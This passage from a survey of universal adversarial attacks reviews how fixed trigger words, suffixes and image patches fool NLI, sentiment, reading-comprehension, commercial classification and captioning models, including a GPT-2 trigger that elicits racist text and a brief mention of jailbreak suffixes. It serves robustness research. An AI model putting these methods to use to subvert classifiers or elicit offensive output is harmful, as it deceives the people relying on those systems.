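The other classifiers judged pairs of sentences from SNLI, a collection in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The group added one trigger word to the second sentence. They computed the triggers by averaging the gradients of two networks, ESIM and a decomposable attention model. They then tested the triggers on a third network, which combined the decomposable attention model with ELMo, a method that computes a word's embedding from its context. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the attack, averaged over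 the five words listed for each label.

| Correct label | ESIM | Decomposable attention | With ELMo, not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5 → 0.8 | 89.5 → 0.5 | 90.9 → 0.6 |
| Neutral | 84.6 → 3.8 | 79.7 → 16.1 | 83.0 → 19.0 |
| Contradiction | 86.3 → 78.3 | 84.8 → 66.6 | 85.2 → 65.8 |

One word made the decomposable attention model classify 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions. On entailment pairs, the triggers also transferred to a third network with almost no loss, though that network shares its design with one of the two source models. Each result covers only one label. If the three labels are equally common, a word that turned every answer into "contradiction" would change about two-thirds of a perfect classifier's answers.

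### Regularities in the training data

Wallace and colleagues attribute the SNLI triggers to how the dataset was built. Some words occur mostly in second sentences with one particular label, and a classifier can use them as a shortcut. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that a classifier can reach 67% accuracy on SNLI from the second sentence alone, even though the label describes how the two sentences relate. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

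A standard measure of such a regularity is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log( p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) )

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is zero when the two are unrelated. If 90% of sentences containing a word are contradictions, compared with a third of all sentences, the PMI is log(0.9/0.333), or about 1.

The trigger words had high pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the labels they caused. Word counts alone were enough to construct triggers, without a search. Three of the words with the highest PMI for contradiction reduced the decomposable attention model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.5% and 3.8%. Wallace and colleagues suspect that contradiction pairs were harder to attack because the models associate entailment with words that the two sentences share. A fixed word cannot increase that overlap in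 every pair.

This closely matches the feature explanation for images. A telltale word fits the definition of a non-robust feature because it helps predict the label and an attacker can add it without changing much else. As in images, such a feature can dominate a prediction without being very useful, here because it is rare. Suppose the word in the example above occurs in 1% of sentences. Relying on it instead of guessing raises accuracy by 57 points on those sentences, but by only 0.57 points overall. But an attacker can add it to every sentence. The evidence is more direct than for images because researchers can simply count words in a dataset, while they have to infer what a faint pattern of pixels has in common with real birds.

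Singla and colleagues found triggers without using any training data. They generated strings of words that a model confidently assigned to one class, then computed triggers on these strings instead of real sentences. On a film-review classifier, the data-free triggers reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 9.6% on positive sentences and from 80.3% to 8.1% on negative ones. Triggers computed from real data reduced accuracy to 9.6% and 7.9%, respectively.

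The words in the generated strings were mostly informative about the class in the real data. Their average PMI percentile was between 68 and 82, depending on the task and class, while randomly chosen words should average about 50. So the attack exploited regularities in the data without using any data, because training had stored them in the weights. The same may be true of some data-free image perturbations, though it is harder to separate stored regularities from the effect of the architecture in the image experiments.

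The triggers were weaker against ALBERT, a transformer used to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. Singla and colleagues write that accuracy fell by more than 70% for both labels, but their table shows it falling from 95% to 45% for one label and from 80.9% to 61.6% for the other.

Word counts explain less in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by copying words from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues put a trigger containing their target answer, such as a city for "where" questions, in front of each paragraph. Triggers made only from words that often surround real answers did barely better than the target answer alone. The triggers found by search exploited the model's tendency to choose answers mostly by type. When the group cut every question down to its question word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" succeeded every time.

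### Fluency and preserved meaning

The first triggers were often meaningless strings, which a filter for unnatural text could catch. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2021) generated more natural triggers to show that such attacks can be harder to detect than people had thought.

Fluency has a convenient measure. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and for a trigger of K tokens one can compute

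F(t) = −(1/K) Σₖ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

A lower F means more predictable text, and e^F is the perplexity. If every token has a probability of 0.01, F is 4.6 and the perplexity is 100. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) use F as a penalty in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* because they expect very unnatural strings to exploit quirks of a single model and fail on others.

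But fluency does not guarantee preserved meaning, as Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) inadvertently show in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. They restricted three-word triggers to common grammatical patterns and penalised high perplexity. Accuracy fell from 91% to 4% on positive film reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative ones. In their tests, the earlier method, which has no such restrictions, reduced accuracy to 9% on both, so making the triggers fluent did little to weaken the attack.

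However, their fluent triggers openly expressed contempt or admiration. A person who reads an insult followed by a glowing review might reasonably call the whole text mixed or negative, so the classifier's answer is not clearly wrong. Even repeating an ordinary negative word three times, without any search, reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 38%. Excluding sentiment words, as Wallace and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem but depends on which words the list includes. Singla and colleagues also used such a list, yet one of their data-free triggers contains a plainly disparaging word twice.

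An ℓ∞ limit keeps a photograph recognisable whatever pattern is added to it. The text attack has no equivalent limit, and an added word can change the correct answer to some questions but not others.

### Newer language models

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacks Jev, a commercial model that takes a developer's question and a text and returns a probability for each permitted answer, but generates no text. The attack adds a suffix of at most 32 tokens. The suffix cannot contain words related to the question, so that the correct answer stays the same. If the question is whether a news story is about sport, for example, the suffix cannot contain words for sport or teams. This rule works well for questions about a text's subject, but would be hard to apply to sentiment, which almost any word can affect.

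For each of nine text collections, Liu and colleagues computed one suffix from ten documents and tested it on 24 or 30 others. They used only documents for which Jev had correctly and confidently answered "yes". The suffixes changed 114 of the 264 answers (43%) from "yes" to "no", ranging from 10% for news stories to 67% for patents. A neutral note changed none of them. The 43% is not a fooling ratio over all inputs, because the test left out documents with the correct answer "no".

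Suffixes tailored to single documents changed only 32% of answers. A universal suffix can't outperform the best tailored suffix on any document, so the tailored search evidently missed many effective suffixes. It stopped after 2,000 queries per document, while the universal search could score 5,000 candidates, each on ten documents.

The wording of the suffixes related mostly to the answer options, not the documents' subject. The SNLI triggers, in contrast, were typical of sentences with one particular label. Jev is a closed model, so outsiders cannot check whether its training data contained a similar pattern.

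Liu and colleagues also tested each suffix on the different questions in the other eight collections. Across the 72 combinations, the suffixes changed an average of 18% of answers. One suffix changed 90% to 100% of answers on five collections and 45% on a sixth, while the other eight suffixes averaged at most about 13%. Generalisation to new questions was therefore possible but uncommon, and it was shown only within one model.

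Soor and colleagues tested transfer between three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B. They report that a suffix of 4 to 10 tokens computed on one model lowers accuracy on the others, over five tasks that include sentiment classification and question answering. But on some tasks, accuracy was already near chance before the attack. Without worked examples in the prompt, TinyLlama was right on 45% of sentiment sentences and Phi-1.5 on 48% of physical-reasoning questions, and both tasks have two possible answers.

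Soor and colleagues therefore also measure how strongly the input supports the correct answer:

log p(correct answer | input) − log p(correct answer | no input)

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 with the input and 0.1 without it, the score is log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39. If a suffix lowers the first probability to 0.2, the score falls to 0.69, even if the predicted label stays the same. Dividing by the probability without the input removes the model's general preference for answers such as "yes".

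According to Liu and colleagues, however, a study of 13 open models found that a related kind of attack, suffixes meant to defeat safety training, transferred poorly and inconsistently. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested one fixed trigger on ordinary classification across a broad range of current large language models.

### Judging free text

The fooling ratio stops being useful when a model generates free-form text, because the output can change without becoming wrong. For example, a captioning model might describe the same photograph as "a dog on a beach" and then as "a dog standing on a beach".

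Researchers can instead check for a chosen output, but the success rate depends on how they judge a match. Suppose an attacker wants the caption "a picture of a cake" for 100 photographs of other things. Twenty captions match it exactly, 40 describe a cake in different wording that still includes "cake", 15 describe the real scene but mention a cake in passing, and 10 describe a dessert without using the word "cake". The remaining 15 are unaffected. The success rate is 20% by exact matching and 75% by a search for the word "cake". It is 70% if a reader accepts any caption mainly about a cake or dessert.

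Wallace and colleagues counted a reading comprehension attack as successful only if the model's answer exactly matched the attacker's target. The triggers succeeded on 32% to 48% of questions, depending on the question type, against the model they were computed for, and on 4% to 50% against three other models. Exact matching is strict but easy to repeat, and it suits a task in which the model copies its answer from the passage.

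It does not suit GPT-2, a language model that continues a text freely. The group computed a trigger to make GPT-2 produce racist output and read 100 samples. They judged 98% to be offensive or about race, but only 63% to contain an explicitly racist statement, so the success rate depends heavily on the criterion. A second language model could judge the samples instead, but it may be vulnerable too. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which fixed pieces of text inflated the scores that such judges gave.

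### One image for many prompts, or one perturbation for many images

An attacker can mount two kinds of universal attack on a model that takes an image x and a text prompt q. The model's answer is f(x, q), and the attacker wants it to be t.

| What stays fixed | What varies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| one picture x and its perturbation δ | the prompt | f(x + δ, q) = t for most q |
| one perturbation v and the prompt q | the picture | f(x + v, q) = t for most x |

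Zhang and colleagues use "cross-prompt generalisation" for a perturbation that works across prompts and "cross-image generalisation" for one that works across images. Cross-prompt generalisation is useful to an attacker who publishes a picture and cannot know what others will ask about it. This attacker can adapt δ to every detail of x, which may be why the cross-prompt perturbations of Luo and colleagues almost never worked on other pictures. Cross-image generalisation is useful to an attacker who controls a camera lens or a feed but not the scene, so they must find a pattern that does not depend on the details of x.

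### A universal attack on image captions

*CaptionFool*, from 2026, is a cross-image attack on BLIP, a captioning model from 2022. For each target word, it computes one perturbation from 20 photographs in the Flickr30k collection. The perturbation changes 7 of the 577 patches into which the paper says BLIP divides a picture, or 1.2%. (A picture of 384 by 384 pixels has only 576 patches of 16 by 16, so the count probably includes an extra token that the transformer adds.)

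This budget limits the area that changes, but not how much the pixels within it change. *CaptionFool* builds on an attack that places no limit on individual pixels, and it mentions limits without giving their values. Its perturbations are therefore closer to visible patches than to the faint patterns of 2016, and the small area alone does not make them imperceptible. A version that changed scattered pixels had to alter 20% to 35% of the picture for comparable success.

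The test used 50 new photographs from COCO. The table gives average success rates in per cent for three groups of target words.

| Target words | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive | 52 | 84 | 94 |
| Offensive | 61 | 89 | 96 |
| Offensive slang | 46 | 78 | 95 |

With three patches, the result ranged from 0% for four of the offensive and slang words to 80% for "bottle". With seven patches, every word reached at least 82%.

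The paper does not define success. It describes the attack as producing arbitrary captions, but one example, "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", seems to add the target word to a description of the real scene. If such captions count as successes, the figures measure how often the target word appears, not how often the attacker controls the whole caption. The paper also gives no rates for unperturbed pictures, whose captions may already contain the target words, since bottles and cakes are among COCO's object categories.

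*CaptionFool* uses "transferability" to mean transfer from Flickr photographs to COCO photographs. It tested only BLIP, with full access to the weights, so it has no results on transfer between models. It leaves newer models such as BLIP-2 and GPT-4V to future work. Under the classification of Co and colleagues, its perturbations have so far been shown to be universal, but not cross-model universal.
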